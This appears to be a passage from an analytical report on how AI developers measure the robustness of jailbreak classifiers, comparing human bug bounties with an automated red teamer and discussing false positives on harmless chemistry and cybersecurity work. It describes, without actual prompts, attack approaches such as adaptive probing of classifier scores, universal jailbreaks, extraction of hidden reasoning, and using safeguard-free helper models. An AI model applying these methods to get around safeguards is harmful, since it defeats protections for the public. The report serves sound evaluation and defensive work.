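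The evidence for better security is weaker, because the final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that the queries are independent, but queries in adaptive attacks are not. Conditions also changed between campaigns. The systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave the attackers sample questions with their rubrics.

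Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. Here they count a jailbreak as universal if it gets answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail. Elsewhere in the paper they require it to work on only a majority of the questions, and by that definition the single high-risk vulnerability, which got answers to at least six, would qualify.

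A paid campaign can also miss jailbreaks that other attackers find. In the campaign against the two-stage cascade, no jailbreak got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But experts working outside the campaign found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What a refusal rate means for users

An attack success rate is evidence of a good classifier only alongside a false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Even blocking 44% of all messages at random would cut an 86% attack success rate to 48%. Two classifiers can be compared only when they match on one of these rates or when one classifier does better on both.

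Small percentages can still affect many people. The next table applies the published refusal rates to ten million harmless exchanges.

| Version | Published rate | Harmless exchanges blocked out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | 44% | 4.4 million |
| Updated version, 2025 | 0.38 points | 38,000 |
| Final system, 2026 | 0.05% | 5,000 |

These numbers are approximate because the published rates measure slightly different things. The 0.38 points are an increase in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the final system flagged during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but according to the paper it covers all queries, including any harmful ones, so the false positive rate should be a little lower and 5,000 is close to an upper limit.

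The announcement also calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, but the earlier figure came from about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that a previous-generation system refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

Even when a classifier works very well, most of the people it blocks may be innocent. Suppose it screens ten million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones, catching 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocking 5,000 of the harmless ones. Only about 2% of its blocks are correct. A company that closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish ordinary users, so it needs repeated blocks or other evidence before closing an account.

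Wrongful blocks fall mainly on people whose work resembles the forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues tested the updated 2025 classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase for general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and 26% of the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small models are too weak at advanced chemistry to identify what is dangerous.

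An average over all users can hide such a problem almost completely. If one exchange in a thousand concerned advanced chemistry and a classifier blocked 26% of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.026 percentage points. To learn how a classifier affects its users, developers would have to report false positives separately for the fields it affects most.

### Wider margins in 2026

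Anthropic's more recent models also have classifiers for cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful work are especially hard to separate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the example of looking for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches users. Attackers do this more often than defenders, so the classifiers block it, although some people have innocent reasons for doing it.

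According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said that the classifiers on Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often than the earlier ones, and the trigger rate on the FrontierBench test fell from 42% to 5%. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, citing the model's greater skill at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers had fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

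In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic announced a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false positives. The cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as on Opus 5, but because of the wider margin, the newer model may block requests that the older one allowed. Anthropic describes the safeguards as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1 and reports that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

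Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in early testing on its own products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds, about three-quarters of the earlier blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That claim matters because raising the blocking threshold alone would also have reduced blocks.

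The number of blocks includes correct ones and changes with what users ask, so a drop in blocks is not necessarily a drop in the false positive rate. Without the original rate, a 55% reduction also does not show how often the classifiers will block a user. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), so a wrongly blocked user often gets a weaker answer rather than none.

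Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its publicly available models "block most cyber work". Security professionals who want fewer blocks can apply for one of three levels of access. Much of this blocked work would not count as a false positive under Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card, which defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". For example, the classifiers are meant to stop penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Such authorized testing is harmless, so blocking it is a false positive under the broader definition, which includes every harmless exchange that a classifier blocks, but not under Anthropic's.

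### Tests by outsiders and of other companies

US and UK government testers found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute later developed its own automated attack. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reported that this attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. The attack triggered many blocked requests, which would normally get an account banned, but the accounts used were exempt.

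Those prices leave out months of research. The institute also notes that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets. The result is consistent with the low vulnerability rates in the human campaigns, since a specialist team can break a classifier that most people would find hard to break. However, those rates do not set a limit on what a well-equipped attacker could do.

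The institute has broken every system it has tested, though some now take more time and skill to break. UK Tech News' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that protection varies between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the head of the institute's red team says that outsiders find it hard to judge how easy jailbreaking is, because social media posts make it look simple while some companies' papers make it look very difficult. The team worked with OpenAI on the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and helped defend against the attacks it found.

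OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute to examine the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm rather than a subject. A subject filter should be harder to fool with a cleverly worded request that is still recognizably about biology, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second stage.

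Anthropic's public record covers attack results and refusals of real traffic for successive versions of its classifiers. No record as detailed seems to exist for the classifiers that guard OpenAI's, Google's or Meta's chatbots. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past Google's Model Armor, and the attacks in *Claudini* got past OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but neither result can be ranked against Anthropic's vulnerability rates. Nasr and colleagues' result concerns prompt injection, the *Claudini* attacks required access to the classifier's internal parameters, and both studies count successes per case or request rather than per thousand queries.

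## Automated attackers compared with human red teamers

Until 2026, the best-known comparisons between automated attackers and humans favoured the humans. Anthropic's tests of Anvil, the automated red teamer it presented in November 2026, strongly favour the program, but Anthropic ran them on its own products, and Anvil had advantages that the human testers may have lacked.

### When people did better

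*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper from Scale AI, reported that human red teamers succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests from HarmBench against models protected by recent defences. Automated attacks on the same defences had reported success rates below 10%. But those attacks sent a single message, while the people could use several turns and adapt to each reply. The study therefore could not separate the effect of human skill from that of a longer conversation.

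Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with automated methods in 2025 and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario. The automated attacks had success rates below 100% against ten of the twelve defences, though they may not have been tested in the same scenarios.

A contest result of this kind measures the success of the whole group and does not show that a typical participant was better than the program. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of succeeding in a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%. The group's success rate is still useful to a developer, because a public product also faces many attackers at once.

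*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) tested a range of ordinary commercial language models as attackers against GPT-4o and found Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro the strongest. It also compared the best attacker with human red teamers and earlier automated methods. This kind of attacker can improve whenever its developer releases a better model, even if no one invents a new attack.

### A goal set in February and met in October

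Anthropic has long relied on bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. On February 19, 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company expected it might one day have to stop attackers, including large state-sponsored teams, who were more sophisticated than any it could imitate with its existing methods. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027.

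The company also said in advance that it would judge success by assessing, in a report, whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate than our bug bounty findings". In October it said it had met this goal, after comparing its automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The comparison covered eight bounty questions on each of three generations of classifier, for 24 pairs in total. The automated system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

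This result is unlikely to be due to luck. The 24 pairs are not independent, because each question appears three times. But even counting each question once, if both sides were equally likely to win each question, the probability that the automated system would win all eight is 1 in 256.

Announcing the criterion beforehand made it harder for Anthropic to pick a flattering comparison. The company still had a lot of freedom, because "more substantial in aggregate" doesn't specify a severity scale or a set of questions, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The goal also included chemical weapons, but the comparison covers only the biological classifiers.

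The number of wins does not show how large they were. 智东西, a Chinese technology outlet that summarized Anthropic's technical post in November, reports that participants in one biology bounty worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. On a question where people have found little or nothing, a mediocre jailbreak is enough to win. However, Anthropic says that Anvil's jailbreaks drew out significant harmful information, so at least some of the wins were more than nominal.

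Anvil's results on the bounty's eight questions suggest that the human participants missed many weaknesses in the classifiers. A developer who had only the bounty results might have concluded that the classifiers protected most of those questions well, so a failed human campaign is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

### How Anvil works

Anthropic built Anvil on an earlier system called Investigator Agent. Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions, which attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can give the sessions some initial ideas. Anvil is an adaptive attacker because each session revises its requests based on earlier results. It relies mainly on Claude's own reasoning and needs no special training for each target.

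Anvil's success depends heavily on which Claude model does the attacking, and stronger models usually succeed more often. Its tools probably matter too. Anthropic's previous best automated system could take back part of a conversation and try again, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. With a similar attack budget, it succeeded at 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil succeeded at 118.

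The attacking model also has to run without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked as many as 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most at the first request, so someone with an ordinary Claude account could not easily build a copy of Anvil. This protects the public but makes Anthropic's results harder for outsiders to check. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) describe an experiment inspired by Anvil in which an OpenAI model tried to make a small open model safer. They left biological and medical questions out of their tests to avoid triggering safeguards. Repeating Anthropic's biology comparison would require either a developer's exemption or a capable model without such safeguards.

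### Cyberattacks and hidden reasoning

Anthropic also compared Anvil with people in two other areas, cybersecurity and hidden reasoning. In cybersecurity, the target model had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. Hidden reasoning is the text a model writes while working out its answer. Anthropic does not want users to extract this text. The next table gives the main results from 智东西's account and Anthropic's announcement.

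| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: more severe jailbreak, 24 pairs of question and classifier | 0 pairs | 23 pairs, 1 tie |
| Cybersecurity: successes in pairs of task and model | 11 of 22 reported, 2 accepted by Anthropic | 24 of 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | about 102,200 | 435 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests in the whole test | about 2.04 million | about 132,000 |

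In the cybersecurity comparison, outside expert teams could attack six tasks on each of four models. They attempted 22 of the 24 task-model pairs and reported success in 11. Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of these, the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run attack code. It accepted the other two, because it counts an attack as successful only if the protected model carries out every step itself. Anvil succeeded in all 24 pairs, taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours to first succeed in each.

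Anthropic's rule of discounting attacks in which another model wrote the dangerous code makes sense for testing a safeguard, because such attacks show little about what the protected model can be made to do. But a real attacker would use whatever combination of models worked. Some of the nine discounted cases may therefore matter for estimating the danger to the public, depending on whether the other model could have done the task alone.

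The rule is also harder to apply to Anvil than to a person, because Anvil consists of capable Claude models that run without safeguards and could do part of the work themselves. According to 智东西, all of Anvil's 24 successes were valid. To check this, an outsider would have to read the records and decide where planning an attack ends and carrying it out begins. It would also help to know whether the experts knew the rule before they started, because otherwise they had no reason to avoid helper models.

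Even by the experts' own count, Anvil leads with a success rate of 100% to their 50%. The discount lowers the experts' rate to 9%, which widens Anvil's lead.

In the test of hidden reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, and the human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. Each figure comes from a single event, and a first success can come early or late by luck. If each side's requests had a fixed and independent chance of success, the 95% interval for the ratio of Anvil's success rate to the experts' would run from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil was very probably more efficient per request, but 235 is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

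In the same test, Anvil succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 target tasks within the number of requests the human red teamers had needed for their first substantial leak. This result depends less on one lucky find than the previous result does. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the human red teamers were about equally severe, so Anthropic says Anvil's main advantages in this test were efficiency and the number of tasks it could cover.

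The experts probably used their own scripts to send requests. They took more than 27 hours to find their first substantial leak and sent 102,200 requests in about that time, or roughly one a second, which is too fast to type by hand. The comparison was therefore between people using scripts and a system that also used an AI model to choose the attacks.

### Whether the two sides had equal chances

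Access to the classifier's scores could explain part of Anvil's lead, because an attacker who sees only final outputs learns much less from each attempt. 智东西's comparison with the older system implies that Anvil had this access.

Bounty participants have usually had slower feedback. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company kept that year's programme invite-only to respond promptly to submissions. Even a prompt response to a finished submission gives an attacker less information than a score after every attempt. If the participants in 2026 worked under similar conditions, a fairer test would give some of them the scores too, or withhold them from Anvil.

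The bounties lasted almost five months, and the comparison covers three generations of classifier. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether people attacked each generation afresh. If it replayed some jailbreaks written for one generation against another, people would have been at a disadvantage in those pairs, because a replayed attack cannot adapt.

Human and automated attack times are hard to compare because the human figures count working hours and the automated ones count elapsed time. The 430 hours in the biology bounty equal about eleven weeks of full-time work for one person. Nine Claude sessions running in parallel for 48 hours would total about the same. Elapsed time still matters in practice. Anthropic says it often has only hours or days to test a model before release, whereas attackers may spend weeks or months on it afterwards.

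Counting requests avoids this problem, and Anvil also did better on that measure, finding more severe biology jailbreaks on average for the same number of requests. But the number of requests doesn't measure how much computation an attack uses. Anvil's Claude sessions may do a lot of computation before sending one request, while a person's script can send thousands of near-copies with very little. The number of requests matters most when a company closes accounts that trigger its classifiers too often. For an attacker with many accounts and little computing power, it may matter much less than the cost of running a strong model.

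A bounty participant can give up on a hard question and spend the time on an easier one, or on another company's programme, whereas Anthropic can keep Anvil working on all eight questions for as long as it likes. The bounty results therefore partly reflect how attractive the rewards were, and a higher reward for the hardest questions might have narrowed the gap.

Anthropic graded the results, and its grading matters more in some tests than in others. A program can check whether an attacker has completed some of the cybersecurity tasks, such as reading a protected piece of text, but the severity of a biology jailbreak is a matter of judgement. An automated attacker can also learn to raise its score without getting more helpful answers, as some people did in Anthropic's first classifier campaign. Independent biologists could reduce this risk by grading the answers without knowing whether a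 human or an automated attacker had obtained them.

### What only people found

Human red teamers used a wider variety of attacks than Anvil. Anthropic sampled the biology attack records of both and had Claude describe the strategies and sort them into 54 kinds. Of these, 30 were used by both, 18 appeared only in the human attacks, and 6 appeared only in Anvil's.

| | Kinds of strategy | Share of all 54 |
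|---|---|---|
| Used by people | 48 | 89% |
| Used by Anvil | 36 | 67% |
| Used by both | 30 | 56% |

Anthropic would have missed a third of the kinds in these records if it had tested with Anvil alone, and a ninth if it had used only human red teamers.

The 18 kinds of strategy that only people used were less successful, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. But a low score may reflect the attacker's execution as much as the idea. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 kinds that both used, so some of the 18 might be more dangerous if Anvil used them. Researchers could test this by giving them to Anvil as initial strategies, which it already accepts.

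That option also makes it harder to say how much Anvil discovered by itself. If its initial ideas came from earlier bounties, some of the 30 shared kinds are human discoveries that Anvil carried out well. Claude has also learned from human-written text, including a large literature on jailbreaks.

The numbers are approximate. Another model, or Claude with different instructions, might have divided the same records into 20 or 100 kinds of strategy and found a different overlap. Anthropic also worked from samples, so a strategy missing from Anvil's sample may still occur in its full records. A strategy that appears in 1% of sessions has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 sessions.

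The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both sides missed. Biologists use a similar method to count animals. They catch and mark one group, catch a second group later, and see how many of the second are already marked. If people found n₁ kinds of strategy, Anvil found n₂ and both found m, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58.

By this estimate, both sides missed about four kinds. The method assumes that the two sides searched independently and that every kind was equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Strategies that are obvious to people are probably obvious to Claude too, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The true number could be much larger.

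Anvil did better with universal jailbreaks. In the latest biology bounty, people submitted a few candidates. Anthropic compared the best two with three that Anvil had found, and Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case. Five jailbreaks are too few for a general comparison. But a single universal jailbreak can undo a classifier's protection for many users, so Anvil's success here matters more to a developer than its smaller range of strategies.

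### Why developers still pay people

Anthropic still uses human testers. Its roadmap, updated on October 19, still lists bug bounties among the methods it will use to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks (Anthropic, 2026). It had also opened a HackerOne programme, announced with its draft severity scale, for security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Other companies also continue to organize human attacks. Gray Swan, whose public contests have supplied attacks for Anthropic's tests, relaunched its contest in October 2026.

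Such programmes can bring in ideas that the developer's system lacks, as the 18 human-only kinds suggest. They also give outsiders a legitimate way to report a jailbreak they have already found, which an internal system cannot do. Subject experts still need to check whether an apparently dangerous answer is correct, because an automated attacker and judge built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

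In Anthropic's cybersecurity test, two expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Human testing is likely to change as programs take over more of the search. People could concentrate on kinds of attack that the programs have not tried, since it makes little sense to pay them to repeat what an automated attacker does in hours. A bounty could encourage this by paying more for a new kind of jailbreak than for a more severe version of a known one.

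Outside testers are the main check on a developer's account of its own safeguards. Anthropic designed Anvil, chose the comparison, defined success and announced the result. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can help independent evaluators get deeper access to AI companies. Evaluators with that access could repeat the comparison using their own graders and give human experts the same information about the classifiers that Anvil receives.

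## Measuring a defence while attackers improve

When Anthropic replaced its older automated attacker with Anvil, the measured success rate on the same 124 cybersecurity tasks rose from 60% to 95% on a similar budget. Luck is unlikely to explain this increase. Anvil failed only six tasks, so it must have succeeded at 43 to 49 tasks that the older attacker failed, while the older attacker succeeded at six at most that Anvil failed.

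Anvil also gets stronger as the Claude model it runs on improves, so each new Claude release can make earlier results out of date, even if the classifier hasn't changed. A published success rate should come with a date and the attacker's version, including the model it ran on.

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". For chemical and biological weapons, it promises instead to keep its safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which date from 2025. To check that promise, a tester has to run today's attacker against the 2025 classifiers as well as the current ones.

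### Testing old and new together

In this invented example, a developer has two versions of a classifier and two versions of an attacker, and tests every combination.

| Attack success rate (invented) | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 10% |
| New attacker | 80% | 40% |

The classifier and the attacker both improved a great deal, so a developer who always tests the latest classifier with the latest attacker would publish a 40% attack success rate twice and appear to have made no progress.

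A simple model helps to read such a table. If a measures the attacker's strength, d the defence's strength and p the success rate, the model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − d.

Exam designers use the same kind of model to compare pupils who sat different papers. The odds of success are p / (1 − p). Against the old attacker, the new classifier cuts the odds from 2:3 to 1:9, a factor of six. Against the new attacker, it cuts them from 4:1 to 2:3, also a factor of six, so the whole improvement carries over. If the new attacker succeeded against the new classifier 70% of the time instead of 40%, the factor would be only 1.7, and most of the improvement would have worked only against the attacker the developer already had.

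By the same measure, replacing Anthropic's older system with Anvil raised the odds of success about 13-fold, from 75:49 to 118:6. A new classifier would have to cut the odds by the same factor just to bring the success rate back to 60%.

Few developers publish a full table of this kind. Anthropic ran Anvil against three generations of its biology classifiers, which would fill one row, but its roadmap reports only the comparison with human testers, not how hard each generation was to break. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a row for a fixed attacker. On stored attacks from an earlier bounty, the previous system blocked 93.1% and the new one 98.3%. This was a good sign, because the previous system had withstood thousands of hours of attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. But participants had written the stored attacks against an early version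 of the classifiers, so the test included none designed for the new system.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

When nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate can show little difference between defences. A tester can instead measure effort, which is the number of queries, hours or dollars an attacker needs for a set share of attacks, usually half, to succeed.

Anthropic used such a measure for the classifiers that stop users from extracting its models' hidden reasoning. Anvil tried to extract the reasoning on problems in mathematics, science and programming. A grader scored how complete each leak was, and only leaks that scored above a set level counted as successes. According to 智东西, Anvil needed 2,631 requests before half of its sessions had succeeded against an early version of the classifier on Opus 5.5, and 9,003 against the current version. For Fable 5.1, the number rose from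 1,254 to 3,764.

Success rates can also make the same improvement look large or small, a problem that an effort measure avoids. For example, if an attack has the same chance of success at every request, and a new classifier raises the number of requests needed for a 50% chance of success from 1,000 to 3,000, the drop in success rate depends on how many requests the test allows.

| Attacker's budget | Success rate before | Success rate after |
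|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 requests | 50% | 21% |
| 10,000 requests | 99.9% | 90% |

A tester limited to 100 requests would report that the new classifier stops two-thirds of the successful attacks, while one limited to 10,000 would report almost no change. Both would find that the attacker needs three times as many requests, provided the first tester can estimate the attack success rate beyond 100 requests.

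Measuring how much effort a defence adds also requires a baseline, because some tasks take a long time even when nothing blocks them. Anthropic had Anvil carry out cyberattacks in a simulated environment through Claude Opus 5, with the model's safeguards on and off. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off, and most took 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. On ExploitBench, the hardest of the four sets of tasks, Anvil averaged about 2,800 messages per task. Part of that effort would have been needed even without the safeguards, because exploiting a software flaw takes work.

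A multiplier does not show whether attackers will give up. If each message cost ten cents, an attack of 2,800 messages would cost $280, which would deter a bored teenager but hardly a criminal group. The dollar cost also falls as computing gets cheaper, so if a tester reports only dollars, an unchanged defence will seem to weaken every year. The number of requests is a steadier measure. It also matters to a company that closes suspicious accounts, because each blocked request is a chance to notice the attacker. More than 84% of Anvil's cybersecurity sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the classifier's boundary, and an ordinary customer who did that might soon lose the account.

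### Attacks that never succeed

Some attacks still haven't succeeded when the tester stops them, so nobody knows how much effort they would have needed. Leaving them out makes the defence look weaker than it is, because only the easy successes remain. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They handle it with a survival curve, which counts each patient for as long as the trial followed them.

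For a red team, the curve shows the share of sessions that have not yet succeeded. Each time a session succeeds, the tester multiplies the current share by

1 − (successes at this point / sessions still running just before it).

Here are eight invented sessions with a limit of 1,000 requests each. Two of them crash early, for reasons unrelated to the attack.

| Requests | Event | Sessions running just before | Estimated share unbroken |
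|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one success | 8 | 87.5% |
| 200 | one success | 7 | 75% |
| 300 | one crash | 6 | 75% |
| 400 | one success | 5 | 60% |
| 500 | one crash | 4 | 60% |
| 800 | one success | 3 | 40% |
| 1,000 | two sessions reach the limit | 2 | 40% |

The share falls below half at 800 requests, so that is the estimated median. A tester who looked only at the four successes would report a median of 300. The curve cannot give an average, because the two sessions that reached the limit might have needed 1,001 requests or a million.

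The method assumes that sessions that stop early would otherwise have done about as well as those that continue. This is usually true when a session crashes, but not when an attacker abandons hopeless sessions. Abandoning them removes the hardest cases, so the curve makes the defence look weaker than it is.

Counting unsuccessful attempts greatly raises the estimate of effort per success in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. Anthropic estimates that the four participants who passed all eight levels each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Most of the others stopped long before 50 hours, but all participants together spent roughly 3,700 hours, or about 925 for each full success. The 50-hour average is a better guide to what a skilled and persistent person can do, while 925 hours is closer to the total work a developer needs from a crowd to get one full success.

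The choice between these numbers affects how well a bounty appears to pay. Anthropic justified the $26,000 top reward in its 2025 bounty by noting that it came to $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak took a skilled person 50 hours. At 925 hours per success, the same reward comes to $28 an hour, which is much less attractive to someone who doesn't know in advance whether they will succeed.

Sometimes every attempt fails. People spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight of the researchers' questions. By the rule of three, finding one takes at least 580 hours on average, at 95% confidence, provided the chance of success is the same in every hour.

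### Three gauges on the same defence

Anthropic measured its protection of hidden reasoning in three ways as the classifiers improved. It replayed a fixed set of attacks, ran Anvil as a live attacker, and calculated how often attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded in real traffic from customers' programs.

| Gauge | Earlier | Later | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks: share missed | 31.5% | 0.4% | 79-fold |
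| Anvil: requests needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4-fold |
| Anvil: requests needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0-fold |
| Real traffic: success rate, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.3-fold |
| Real traffic: success rate, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% | – |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The number of fixed attacks the classifier missed fell by a factor of 79, while an attacker that could adapt to it needed only about three times as many requests. AI4I found a similar contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*.

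Replaying fixed attacks is fast and gives comparable results each time, so it is useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced a fixed weakness. It cannot detect a weakness that none of the stored attacks exploits, and when the miss rate is already 0.4%, it can show almost no further improvement.

A live attacker can find new weaknesses, but only those within its ability. Anvil's results might not change if a classifier became weaker against the kinds of strategy that only human red teamers used in the biology tests. Comparing two versions of a classifier is also fair only if the same version of Anvil, running on the same Claude model, attacks both.

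Real traffic shows what attackers do, but a company can count only the attempts it recognizes. An attack that escapes monitoring is missing from both the successes and the total. Zhang and colleagues report that their system, in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations, has since June 2026 revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Any success rate calculated before then would have left that misuse out.

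The rate in real traffic also depends on who is attacking. If 1,000 attempts include 200 from practised attackers who succeed half the time and 800 from beginners who succeed 5% of the time, the overall success rate is 14%. If 150 of the practised attackers' attempts move to another company's model, the rate falls to under 8% with no change in the defence. The 0% for Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since a true rate of almost 6% could plausibly produce no successes in 50 attempts.

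Anthropic cautions that it cannot credit the whole fall in real attacks to Anvil, because it made several other improvements to its protections in the same period. It also reports that better results in the Anvil tests coincided with fewer successful attacks in real traffic. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the tests predict what happens in real traffic, because any two measures that improve over the same months will be correlated. A stronger test would be to use Anvil's results to predict which of two classifiers will do better in real traffic, then run both at the same time on separate shares of that traffic.

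### A bank of stored sessions

A full run of Anvil takes about a day, which is too slow for comparing many versions of a classifier. Anthropic therefore built a bank of 79 sessions for the hidden reasoning tests. Each session pairs a task with a strategy that has already worked, so the attacker does not have to rediscover it. Testing with the bank takes three hours and has ranked the versions of the defence in the same order as the full test.

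Testing eight versions now takes as long as testing one did before. The matching order is more reassuring the more versions Anthropic compared. A bank that carried no information would still put three versions in the right order by chance one time in six, but would do so for six versions only one time in 720.

The order may also change later, because the bank contains only strategies that worked against earlier defences. When developers fix the weaknesses those strategies exploit, results on the bank improve even if a fresh search would find new weaknesses just as quickly. Frequent use of the bank makes this worse, because a developer who tries 50 versions and keeps the one that scores best will partly select for luck and for resistance to those 79 sessions in particular.

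The remedy is to run the full search from time to time and add the attacks it finds to the bank. But a new bank is usually harder than the old one, so a defence tested on it may appear to have weakened. Statisticians solve the same problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index: they price both baskets in the same month. A red team can run the old and new banks once on the same version of the classifier and use the difference to link the two series. If two classifiers rank differently on the two banks, the old bank is no longer useful.

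### Fixing a fault and becoming robust

Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a repair that people could easily mistake for general robustness. Within 18 days of the government order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

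The 99% rate shows that Anthropic repaired the reported fault. Finding out how far the repair extends would require increasingly difficult tests: the original requests, the same technique with other wording and other software, different techniques that aim at the same behaviour, and finally new attackers who know about the new classifier. A high rate on one test does not guarantee a high rate on the next. Anthropic describes the classifier as aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report, which should make it broader than a filter for particular wordings. That breadth also made it wrongly block more requests in routine coding and debugging.

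In the same announcement, Anthropic calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model, and expects people to still find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It aims to work with its partners to find the serious ones before anyone else does.

A 2025 experiment by Anthropic comes closer to measuring robustness. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming campaign by date, had language models write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variations. When it tested the classifier on the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, so what the classifier learned from old attacks mostly carried over to attacks it had not seen.

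The later attackers had been working against the old classifier, however, and could not respond to the retrained one. Many of their attacks were probably refinements of earlier ones, because both halves came from the same campaign. Part of the improvement may also have come from the classifier blocking more overall. Its false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could reverse that increase by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

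### How fast a developer must repair

If new jailbreaks will keep appearing, a developer can also measure how often a working one is available to the public. Let t be the average time from one repair until someone publishes the next jailbreak, and r the time the developer then takes to repair it. The share of time during which a public jailbreak works is

r / (t + r).

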